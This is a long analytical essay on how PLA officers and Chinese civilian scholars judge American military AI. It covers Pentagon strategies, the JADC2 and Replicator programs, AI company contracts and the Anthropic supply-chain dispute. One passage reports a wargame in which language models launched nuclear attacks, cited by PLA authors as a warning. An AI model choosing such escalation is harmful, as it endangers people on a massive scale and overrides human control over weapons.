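# How Chinese Military Analysts Assess the American Advantage in Military AI

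## Who writes about American military AI in China, and how much weight do the texts carry?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has about two million soldiers and answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state. Its officers, instructors and engineers write a great deal about artificial intelligence (AI) in war, as do civilians at Chinese universities and arms companies. Throughout this writing, they treat the United States as the rival to catch. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, put the output at thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles, most of them only in Chinese.

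Foreign researchers read these texts to learn what the PLA thinks of American military AI. In English, a speech by Xi Jinping, a chapter in an academy textbook and an essay by a professor can all be reported as what "China believes". These sources carry very different weight, partly because they come from different institutions.

### The institutions

The Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA and has had seven seats since 2017. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted only two members left in August 2026: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. In January the defense ministry had announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department.

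PLA Daily (解放军报) is the commission's official newspaper. It began publication in 1956 and has circulated publicly since 1987, though most of its readers are serving personnel. Besides news, it publishes signed essays on military theory, which foreign researchers often quote.

Three academic institutions, including China's National Defense University and the Academy of Military Sciences, supply many of the authors. The university is the PLA's highest academy, sits directly under the Central Military Commission and trains commanders from senior colonel upward. The Academy does most of the work on operational concepts, the PLA's ideas of how its forces should fight. Both have published editions of the *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), a core textbook for senior officers. According to Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the American National Defense University, in China Brief's *What I Learned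 From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), the Academy published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and the Chinese university published editions in 1999 and 2015, with revisions in 2017 and 2020.

The National University of Defense Technology is the Chinese military's engineering school. Its College of Intelligence Science produces enough AI research that *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews every journal article by its faculty. Its staff also write about strategy. Fu Wanjuan, a professor there, has argued that AI should help the PLA open a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries.

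Field units also contribute. Between January 2024 and July 2025, Wang and colleagues found one or two PLA Daily articles a month on AI and the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, deciding on a strike, carrying it out, and checking the result. Some were by officers from an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command and from the Henan Provincial Military District.

### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

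PLA writers describe modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives the force modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization connects those weapons and collects digital data from them. Intelligentization adds AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

Informatized warfare is war organized around networks, sensors and precision weapons. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, ties the idea to the worldwide debate over a "Revolution in Military Affairs". In such a war, computers go from aiding armies to deciding battles, because they give commanders a fuller picture sooner and let them strike accurately from much farther away. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is war in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. Wirth describes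 the change as a move from contests between systems to contests between algorithms. A more precise definition is hard to find, since as of 2024 the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Bresnick thought the vagueness was deliberate.

The idea entered official guidance gradually:

- In October 2017 Xi urged the PLA, in a speech to the Party congress, to speed up intelligentization.
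- In 2019 the drafters of the defense white paper, a public statement of defense policy, called intelligentized warfare "visible on the horizon".
- In August 2020 China's National Defense University released its revised *Science of Military Strategy*, with new passages on the subject.
- The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, directed the military to "accelerate integrated development" of all three stages together.
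- In October 2022 Xi's report to the next Party congress called on the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of informatized and intelligentized warfare, and to develop unmanned, intelligent forces faster.

Wuthnow concluded in China Brief that the 2020 textbook offered new detail but no fundamental rethinking. Comparing it with the 2017 version, Wuthnow found the main new passage in a section on "informationized local wars", whose intelligentized features, according to the textbook, were becoming steadily more apparent. Most of the chapters on the individual services gained a demand for intelligentized capabilities. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, goes too far in calling the textbook a decisive doctrinal turn that made intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm. In 2025 Wirth still found that the term had not become a programmatic formula. A PLA author who writes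 as if intelligentized war had already arrived is therefore going beyond the official position.

### Ranking the texts

The most useful guide to how much authority a Chinese text carries is *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study of how Beijing warns an opponent before it uses force. Godwin and Miller found that a statement's weight depends on the office behind it. The Party's general secretary outranks a Politburo member, who outranks a provincial chief. Newspaper articles also differ in rank. Editorials and "commentator articles" in People's Daily express the views of the Party's Central Committee, but signed articles in the same paper do not. The equivalent unsigned pieces in PLA Daily express the views of that newspaper as an institution and rank at least one level lower.

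Godwin and Miller did not rank textbooks or journals. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, relays a test for judging books that comes from the CNA Corporation, an American research organization. By this test, authoritative books tend to have editorial committees and to have gone through several PLA departments, while books by individually named authors carry less weight. Together, these rules give a rough order of authority for writing on military AI.

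| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches | Xi, then other senior leaders by office | The direction of policy, with little technical detail |
| Official documents | Party, government or commission | Agreed public positions |
| Teaching texts | An academy or a commission department | What officers have to learn |
| Unsigned editorials | The newspaper as an institution | The official line on a subject |
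| Signed theory articles | The named authors, with editors' approval | What an officer may argue in public |
| Journal papers | The named authors | Technical problems and research directions |
| News items repeating American reports | The original American source | Which American claims reach Chinese readers |

Defense white papers have no legal force and do not direct the PLA's planning, although they look like strategy documents, as Chang points out in a guest post for the Center for International Maritime Security. China's actual military strategy is a set of "military strategic guidelines", which the commission last renewed in 2019, according to Wuthnow and Fravel in *China's military strategy for a 'new era'*. The commission has not published them, so the 2020 textbook matters more than a textbook normally would. A lieutenant general led its drafting team, which probably had access to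 the guidelines or other non-public material. The textbook is still teaching material, not doctrine. Some teaching texts are more political than military. In November 2025, Xinhua's *Outline of Xi's thought on strengthening military published* announced one that the commission's Political Work Department had compiled for political theory courses at military universities.

The authority of signed PLA Daily essays is the hardest to judge. Lim stresses that nothing appears in the paper without institutional authorization, which could suggest that every essay is official, but Godwin and Miller's rule suggests otherwise. Both can be right if a single essay shows only what the editors will tolerate, while a claim that dozens of authors repeat over several years shows a position the institution has chosen to keep. Mattis says more bluntly that most published opinions on tactics are just opinions,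 not statements of what the PLA intends. He also complained that English-language reports cite retired officers and academics more often than senior commanders.

The most authoritative texts are not necessarily the most candid. Wang and colleagues note that news reports and opinion pieces follow the Party's line more closely than academic studies do, and may leave out inconvenient weaknesses. A journal paper by an obscure engineer can be a better guide to what fails in practice than a leader's speech. High-ranking texts establish the official position and little else. *PLA Daily* and *People's Daily*, for example, attributed the January 2026 removals to corruption and damage to Party control, among other things, but *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) recounts that outside analysts still offer competing explanations.

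### When the evidence is American

PLA authors often base their arguments on foreign material. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article in PLA Daily in January 2025, discusses how war would be changed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Rong and Hu both belong to the joint operations college of China's National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so he would be as well placed as anyone to report PLA experiments on the subject.

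In their essay, Rong and Hu cite a wargame in which language models launched nuclear attacks as evidence of the danger of giving AI authority over weapons. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on the danger of losing control, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari on manipulation through language. They credit the wargame to Cornell University, but researchers at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern ran it; Cornell hosts the website where those researchers posted their paper. The error suggests that Rong and Hu were working from a secondhand account.

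An analyst who cited this essay as a Chinese finding about AI and escalation would be citing American research. Chinese claims about American strength can also come from American sources. When a PLA writer repeats the Pentagon's account of how fast a targeting program works, or an American newspaper's report of an AI-assisted strike, the Pentagon or the newspaper is still the only source. The article is good evidence of which American claims PLA officers read and take seriously, but it is no further evidence that those claims are true.

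### Three ways to read the literature

Close reading examines a single text in detail. The translator who put Rong and Hu's essay into English looked up the authors' careers, annotated the loaded words, and found no visible follow-up to the essay in later PLA writing. An analyst who read only the essay could easily have mistaken it for the start of a debate. Wuthnow's comparison of textbook editions is safer to rely on, because a drafting team had to agree on the changes.

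Other researchers review a selected set of texts. Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from a 19-month period, adding journals as earlier finds led them to new ones. For some articles they could get only an abstract, and they had no reliable way to tell an important paper from a minor one. Their 16 journals are mainly engineering titles, such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and do not include *China Military Science*, a leading journal of military theory, so the set represents engineers better than strategists. Bresnick concentrated on 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common pessimism is across the PLA.

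Counting keywords across a whole corpus avoids hand-picking texts, and Lim's search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles is the largest example here. A count measures how often a phrase appears, not whether the writers believe it, and it includes ritual phrases and considered arguments alike. Counts also can't explain why a topic is absent, since editors may have banned it or writers may never have thought of it.

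In *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications*, Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy (2021) propose that readers of Chinese scholars outside the PLA give priority to those with observable influence on policy. They expect these scholars' publications to matter more as foreigners lose direct access to scholars in China. Purchasing records offer a different check. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul read thousands of PLA requests for proposals to see what the force was trying to buy.

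### Limits that no method removes

Editors and officials influence what outsiders can read. Bresnick warns of self-censorship and of censors who may remove whole publications. Official control over theory tightened further on March 1, 2026, when new regulations on military theory work took effect. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, describes a system in which managers approve and fund projects, inspect them in progress and evaluate the results. Some research tasks go directly to chosen units and others to the winners of open competitions.

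Authors have a financial reason to exaggerate. An engineer at a missile institute who describes a frightening American lead is also making a case for funding missile research. No author admits to this motive, so it remains an inference, but PLA Daily complained in its coverage of the new regulations of "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration" in theory work.

Some texts are meant for foreign readers. Mattis describes many voices in Chinese publishing that deliberately distort, some to rally the Chinese public and some to deter an adversary. Confident talk of defeating American systems may be a message to Washington. PLA authors also tend to blur the distinction between the capabilities the force has and those it wants. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the cycle from observation to action, with no concrete application.

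The PLA keeps some discussion in classified or internal journals, and in January 2025 the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025) reported new rules against information leaks. Even authors inside the PLA may not know about its latest systems, or may lack permission to write about them. A subject's absence from the open literature is therefore weak evidence that the PLA has ignored it.

Translation also introduces errors. "Informatized" and "informationized" translate the same Chinese word, so one doctrine can look like two. The Chinese term for AGI is riskier to translate because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". A translator who picks the wrong sense can make a plan to spread ordinary software look like an attempt to build machines that rival the human mind.

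## How do Chinese military analysts read the Pentagon's AI strategies and programs?

PLA authors mostly read the Pentagon's AI strategies as stages of one long effort to keep American military superiority. They respect American planning and research, and their main doubt is whether the armed services can work together. PLA judgments are easy to find on the Third Offset Strategy and the command network JADC2, but not on the Replicator drone program or the January 2026 strategy, where the nearest Chinese readings come from civilian scholars and more general military studies.

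### The Third Offset Strategy and Project Maven

Chuck Hagel, then US secretary of defense, announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's greater numbers. The first two relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and on precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) described the third as largely a technology strategy focused on autonomy and AI, and warned that the United States might not keep a lead in either.

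Li Minghai, deputy director of a training center for war and crisis response at China's National Defense University, called the American military the "front-runner" in intelligentized warfare. In *用智能化应对网络空间战* (roughly, "answer cyberwar with intelligentization"), Li (2018) argued that Washington meant to build "disruptive" technologies such as AI into the Pentagon's combat networks, raise its conventional deterrence to a new level, and thereby set the rules for winning the next war. Li warned that an army that misjudged where technology was heading would face a "technological generation gap" and a national security crisis. Li's remedy was to "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车), a racing term for passing a faster car on a turn.

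This was only a signed opinion piece in the newspaper Global Times, but the fear it expressed was common. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reviewed a wide range of Chinese texts and found the same worry about a generational gap. It also concluded that careful study of American initiatives had shaped the PLA's first ideas about AI in war, though the two militaries might well diverge later. According to Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), the official 2019 defense white paper raised the worry in more general terms, warning that the gap with the world's leading militaries could widen and that adversaries could surprise the PLA technologically.

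Project Maven was an early practical test of the Third Offset's ideas. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team" to run deep learning on intelligence data in the fight against the Islamic State. Officials soon committed to a deadline, as the title of the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* shows. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the system reached the battlefield after about six months of research, so a foreign reader would have been right to believe the Pentagon's stated deadline.

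PLA assessments of Maven's first years are hard to find, but the project may have influenced the terms Chinese theorists use. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American defense think tank CSBA, notes that Chinese theorists often use "algorithmic warfare" for war that depends on people and machines working together, and that Work had used similar language. The similarity suggests a link but doesn't prove that the Chinese theorists took the idea from Maven.

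Some Chinese researchers studied the Pentagon's research projects rather than its strategies. *Analysis of Layout of U.S. Defense Pre-research in Field of Data Intelligence* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2020) examined ten projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its four authors came from a state electronics company, Tsinghua University and China's National Defense University, and the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission funded their work. They credited DARPA with a leading role in cultivating AI. They advised China to break its bottlenecks in basic research, develop shared technologies that it fully controls, and design military uses for the results. The funding makes the paper better evidence of institutional interest than Li's newspaper column.

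### JADC2: a successful test and a long list of obstacles

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's plan to link troops and databases on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so that any service's sensors can guide any other service's weapons. The US Air Force ran its pilot project, the Advanced Battle Management System.

The fullest PLA assessment of the plan came early, in a 2020 PLA Daily article by Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang of the Academy of Military Sciences' war research institute. They began with what the Americans had achieved. In a first test in December 2019, F-22 and F-35 fighters, a destroyer, army rocket launchers and a radar had shared one picture of the battlefield. Li and Zheng called this an "organic integration" of the services' main weapons, a strong conclusion to draw from one test. They also repeated, without comment, an American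 general's claim that an experimental army unit of about 1,500 people had changed the course of the battle in "at least 10" exercises or wargames.

They were much more critical when they explained why the plan would be hard to carry out. An advantage in one domain would probably be local and temporary, so the services would have to combine their capabilities at exactly the right time and place. Even connecting the existing operations centers was difficult. In combat the volume of data would grow quickly, much of it redundant or false, and the Americans had no near-term way to provide the bandwidth or tell true reports from fake ones.

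The organizational objections were more fundamental. Commanders would need new authority over one another's forces, but American joint commands were still built around the separate services. Each service also bought its own equipment, and Li and Zheng expected that, with limited money, each would fund its own forces before shared ones. They also thought many people in the American military undervalued data and communications because these are invisible.

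Li and Zheng relied partly on American sources. They opened with a report on problems in the Air Force project by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and also drew on a Congressional Research Service paper and remarks by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their doubts may therefore owe as much to American auditors as their praise does to American generals. The essay also has a political purpose. The headline writers called the concept full of "Cold War thinking", and Li and Zheng closed by asking whether it might lead to total or nuclear war. These passages are not much help in judging whether the network will work, but the practical objections are specific enough to be assessed separately.

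Li and Zheng never mention AI. They treat JADC2 as a problem of data links, budgets and command authority. Wen Yu's companion article on the same page doesn't mention AI either. It compares the new concept with the US Army's older "multi-domain" one and places both halfway between a vision and a doctrine, a careful description of something the Pentagon had announced but not yet built.

*Analysis of Joint All-Domain Operations* (2022) does give AI a role in the American concept. Chen, Wu and their colleagues, who wrote it, are engineers at an institute of China's state shipbuilding company, not PLA officers. They wrote that AI could help commanders plan and assess operations, fuse data from different sensors, predict how a situation would develop, and match weapons to targets as conditions changed. They also wrote that the Americans had moved "rapidly" from theory to joint live-fire exercises,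 which had tested the force's ability to fight jointly. Li and Zheng, who looked at the start of the same effort, had expected it to take a long time.

Two civilian economists, Hou and Zhang (2024), took a middle position in *Investments in the U.S. military Joint All-Domain Command and Control*. They credited the network with "certain" interim results and also discussed its challenges. They estimated spending on it using the Pentagon's 2024 budget request and reports by Govini, an American data company. Their article appeared in a journal of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

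American officials think the need to counter JADC2 drives the PLA's concept of Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, according to South China Morning Post's *US military urged to act faster on interlinked warfare system*. The concept aims to align Chinese forces "from cyber to space". This is an American inference about Chinese motives, but if it is correct, PLA planners took JADC2 seriously, whatever PLA Daily published about its prospects.

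### Replicator and the problem of delivery

The Pentagon unveiled Replicator in August 2023. According to The Intercept (2024), the plan was to field thousands of cheap autonomous ships, aircraft and small attack drones that American forces could lose in large numbers while still overwhelming Chinese forces. Few American programs have been aimed so openly at the PLA, yet PLA assessments that mention it by name are hard to find, perhaps only because the discussion takes place in internal journals.

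The closest substitute is *Development of the intelligent unmanned systems of US military*, a 2024 article in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology. It surveys American unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air, and its assessment is admiring. It concludes that the Americans plan from the top down, tie new concepts closely to trials in combat, and turn technical advantages into military capability "in good time".

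Replicator is weak evidence for that last judgment. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the program started with $1 billion, ran into delays, rising costs and software problems, and missed its August 2025 delivery target. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The program's founders, Hicks and Sherman, are more positive in *Move Fast and Scale*, which presents its early results as a source of lessons for reform. Chinese analysts would also be wrong to dismiss the effort. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a civilian Chinese analysis from Fudan University, cites an American report that the administration wanted to raise the new group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

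### Two Chinese studies of the 2023 strategy

In November 2023 the Pentagon published its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, which merged earlier strategies for AI and for data. It set out five aims: better understanding of the battlefield, adaptive planning of forces, fast and resilient kill chains, resilient supply and support, and efficient administration.

*The Adjustment of U.S. Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), by Si Menghan, Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, is a full study of the document. The three are from the National University of Defense Technology and the national security college of China's National Defense University, so this is PLA scholarship. It appeared in the *Journal of Intelligence* (情报杂志), which a provincial institute for scientific information publishes.

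The analysts read the strategy closely and also analyzed it quantitatively. They found that the main changes from earlier strategies concerned data, facilities, talent and cooperation. They asked what had caused these changes, judged the likely effects and drew lessons for China. They called the strategy a "milestone" in the American military's digital and intelligent transformation and expected it to guide American use of AI for some time.

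They thought Washington was motivated both by the Pentagon's internal need to keep up with a fast-moving technology and by a desire to win its competition with other great powers. The first motive implies that the Pentagon would have had to rewrite its plans even without a Chinese rival. They still expected the result to be a sharper AI arms race and a worse security environment for China.

The paper's advice is meant to help China build an intelligentized military and govern AI safety. The English abstract makes the paper sound more combative than the Chinese abstract does. The English phrase is "propose countermeasures", while the Chinese is 启示建议, which is closer to "lessons and suggestions".

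Calling a strategy a milestone within about a year of its publication also gives a plan a lot of credit. Another group at the National University of Defense Technology looked for firmer evidence. In *The development status of U.S. military artificial intelligence technology*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) examined project investment and academic output as well as strategy. They found sustained high spending and a "relative advantage" in top-level and original research. That phrase is more measured than Li Minghai's "front-runner", but budgets and papers cannot show what a unit in the field can do.

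Liu and Li (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* ("the trend toward AI in US military strategy and its effects"), also traced American policy from the Third Offset to the 2023 strategy. Liu Shengxiang, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, and Li Zhihao, a doctoral student there, are civilians who do not write for the PLA. They agreed with Si and colleagues that new technology and great-power rivalry were driving the changes, and added a third cause, an old American belief that technology wins wars. They also thought Washington was acting out of anxiety because it saw its military lead shrinking.

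Liu and Li expected an arms race in which each side spends more and feels less safe, a weaker nuclear deterrent, and an age of "algorithmic warfare" in which data and computing speed matter more than numbers of troops. They advised China to keep talking to the United States to avoid being dragged into an arms race, and also to speed up its AI industry and modernize its national security system in case talking fails. Ding and Jiang (2025), also civilians, wrote in the same journal a year later. Their paper, *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, put the military build-up first and global rules second.

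Liu and Li's article is the clearest case of treating American goals as existing capabilities. They wrote that two Pentagon AI projects, Entropy and Smart Sensors, had "greatly" improved American intelligence work, though their own footnote describes Smart Sensors as a prototype. They also stated that precision strikes let the United States reach its military goals with almost no civilian deaths, a claim the Pentagon itself would hesitate to make. To show that AI research funding was growing, they cited the Pentagon's entire 2023 research budget of $130.1 billion. They put funding for AI, military 5G, quantum computing and related basic technologies at $3.3 billion, about 2.5 percent of that budget.

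They reported no delay, overrun or failure in any American program, although they had evidence of trouble. In a footnote, they cited a Chinese news article with a headline about "multiple obstacles" to the Pentagon's idea of integrated deterrence, but they used it only to explain what the idea meant.

Liu and Li also made more obvious mistakes. They translated the "Offset" in Third Offset as 开启, "opening", where Li Minghai had used the standard 抵消. They also placed the Pentagon's AI policy at the level of the secretary of state. These mistakes suggest that they were summarizing many American documents without knowing much about the institution that wrote them. The article is still useful for understanding how Chinese civilian scholars see American intentions, but much less useful for learning what American forces can do.

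### The January 2026 Acceleration Strategy

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* dates the launch of the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to January 9, 2026. The strategy aims to create an "AI-first" force and includes seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in warfighting, intelligence and administration. They include Swarm Forge; Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations; Open Arsenal, which turns technical intelligence into new capabilities; and Agent Network, which is for planning campaigns and managing battles.

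*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, welcomed the strategy as an attack on bureaucratic friction, which it called America's "Achilles' heel". On this view, the Pentagon has the technology but cannot spread it through the force, while China is good at doing so. The Chinese survey of unmanned systems had praised the Americans for getting technology into service on time, so each side seems to see the other as better at putting technology into use.

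PLA assessments of the 2026 strategy are as hard to find as those of Replicator, so this account relies on an analysis from Fudan University, which is civilian and written in English, and therefore partly for foreign readers. The Fudan analysts saw speed as the main theme and thought the Pentagon wanted to import "Silicon Valley-style rapid iteration" into weapons development. They also thought the structure of American efforts had changed. Earlier ones had been separate projects, such as image recognition or the control of unmanned vehicles, whereas the new ones connect commercial models, cloud computing and operational data in a permanent system that the military can keep upgrading.

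That second point is more perceptive than a list of project names, but the analysts took their description of the projects from a January 12 Pentagon press release. In June 2026 they wrote that Agent Network "is utilized" for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. *Department of Defense Launches AI Agent Network to Accelerate Military Intelligence* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported the project's launch in July. An officer listing American capabilities from the Fudan article would have included a planning tool that the Pentagon had not yet launched.

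## What do they make of the Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies?

Between January 2024 and August 2026, leading AI companies went from restricting military use of their models to running them on the Pentagon's classified networks. Most Chinese commentary on this change comes from newspapers, business websites and university scholars. The clearest statement from the military is one answer by a defense ministry spokesman at a press conference.

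### The contracts

In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its policy's ban on any military or war-related use of its language models with a rule telling users not to harm themselves or others, including by developing weapons. Zhao and Ren (2024) covered the change for the newspaper Global Times in *警惕!美军动向* (roughly, "Beware: moves by the US military"). They noted that an OpenAI spokesman called the new wording clearer but would not say whether "harm" covered all military uses.

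The first large awards came on July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Together they could cost as much as $800 million, but might cost much less. The office wanted "agentic" software, which carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time.

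On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its whole workforce, with Google's Gemini as the first model (War Department, 2025). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. By the end of August, 1.7 million of the workforce of about 3 million had used it. On August 31, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company.

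These numbers count people who have used the platform but don't measure how often they use it or what they gain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the new versions of ChatGPT and Grok handle sensitive but unclassified information, and that most military work is unclassified paperwork in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The launch was clumsy. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers without warning, and some staff in one army office wondered whether hackers had sent it.

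The agreements of May 1, 2026 matter more for operations. They let SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon later added Oracle as the eighth company. Google had reportedly signed its own classified agreement in April. According to the Fudan University analysts, that agreement says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. It also gives Google no power to veto a lawful government decision.

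### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the May list. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

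The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had previously reserved for companies from adversary countries, such as Huawei. He signed the formal determination on March 3. According to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026), he also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

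Anthropic sued, and two courts have ruled because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found the first designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin blocked the wider measures against the company but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as central to the ruling. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

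On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Fusion of Silicon Valley and the military

Chinese journalists wrote about an alliance between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon well before these contracts. In a Global Times feature from about 2022, Ding, Wang and Gu asked why the Pentagon had "politicized" Silicon Valley. They traced the change to a visit by defense officials in December 2014 and the opening of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit there in 2015. They thought government guidance and money had drawn in companies with an antiwar tradition, and that the two sides had begun to influence each other.

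Zhao and Ren took the same view of OpenAI's policy change in 2024. They called the relationship 勾连, which is close to "collusion". They pointed to executives who had moved from Lyft, Apple and Google into Pentagon posts, and contrasted the 2018 protest by thousands of Google employees against Project Maven with the defense work Google took on a few years later. Almost all their facts came from Western outlets, including Semafor, Wired and the Financial Times, to which they added comments from two Chinese civilians. One of them, the military commentator Song Zhongping, said that whoever holds the high ground in AI will hold the initiative on the battlefield, and imagined a war with human soldiers on only one side.

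Other civilian writers reached similar conclusions. *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* (Shi, 2025), an opinion piece in China Daily, opened with a soldier's headset made by the defense company Anduril. *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot*, published by the business website TMTPost, referred to the technology giants' "government dependence". Liu and Li, the two Shanghai academics, listed the fusion of military and civilian industry among the aims of American strategy.

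Chen and Yi expressed some caution in *五角大楼与硅谷企业组建“AI军工复合体”?*, another Global Times feature. They put a question mark after "AI military-industrial complex" in the title and wrote that the results of the cooperation remained to be seen.

The contracts support part of this reading. OpenAI dropped an explicit ban on military use, and about two and a half years later its product was available across the Pentagon. But "fusion" exaggerates the money involved. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million, that would be less than 1 percent of the research budget that Liu and Li cite for the Pentagon in 2023. The word also implies that companies and government want the same thing, but in February 2026 one of the four companies with a contract clearly wanted something different from the government.

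### Disorder in Washington, or a state that always wins

Two surveys collect Chinese reactions to the dispute. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* covers social media and official and semi-official outlets. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes mainly from the news and business sites Guancha, 36Kr, The Paper and TMTPost. Neither survey counts articles, so they can't show how common any view is. Neither identifies a PLA author among the people reacting.

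Many of the reactions are gleeful because of Anthropic's record with China. The company had cut off Chinese-controlled firms in September 2025 and pressed Washington to restrict China's access to computing power. In the week of the Pentagon ultimatum, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. Writers at 36Kr suggested that Anthropic had timed the accusation to help it win the contract dispute. Such commentary is better evidence of Chinese feelings about Anthropic than of Chinese views of American military power.

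Some commentators saw disorder. A Chinese outlet quoted by the Atlantic Council found "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". The Paper, a state-affiliated outlet, described a contest between Silicon Valley and Washington and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. TMTPost, having earlier stressed how much the technology giants depended on government, predicted the end of the alliance between Silicon Valley and Washington.

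American officials did give these writers evidence to cite. Two federal courts ruled in opposite ways on parallel designations within a month. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called its newest model, Mythos, "a separate national security moment". Trump had said a week earlier that the company was "shaping up". But TMTPost's prediction failed nine weeks after Trump's order, when the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies.

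Another group thought the outcome had never been in doubt. These commentators argued that companies may choose whether to take part in defense work but cannot dictate how an army uses the technology. TMTPost wrote that power was bound to crush "idealists" who tried to balance commerce and ethics. ChinaTalk found that many Chinese observers believed China had settled the question long ago by never letting companies think they could set limits on military use.

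As evidence, some commentators cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training whenever a model reached a set danger threshold. That promise concerned how the company develops its models, so dropping it shows little about who controls the models' military use. The contracts are better evidence, and they are mixed. Google's contract sets limits but gives the company no veto. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published on February 28, describes added language that rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, so the government accepted at least one written limit on a use that Anthropic had also refused. Anthropic lost the work but kept its two prohibitions, and the California judge stopped the wider punishment. The claim that "the state always prevails" is therefore too strong, although it describes the Pentagon's choice of suppliers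 fairly well.

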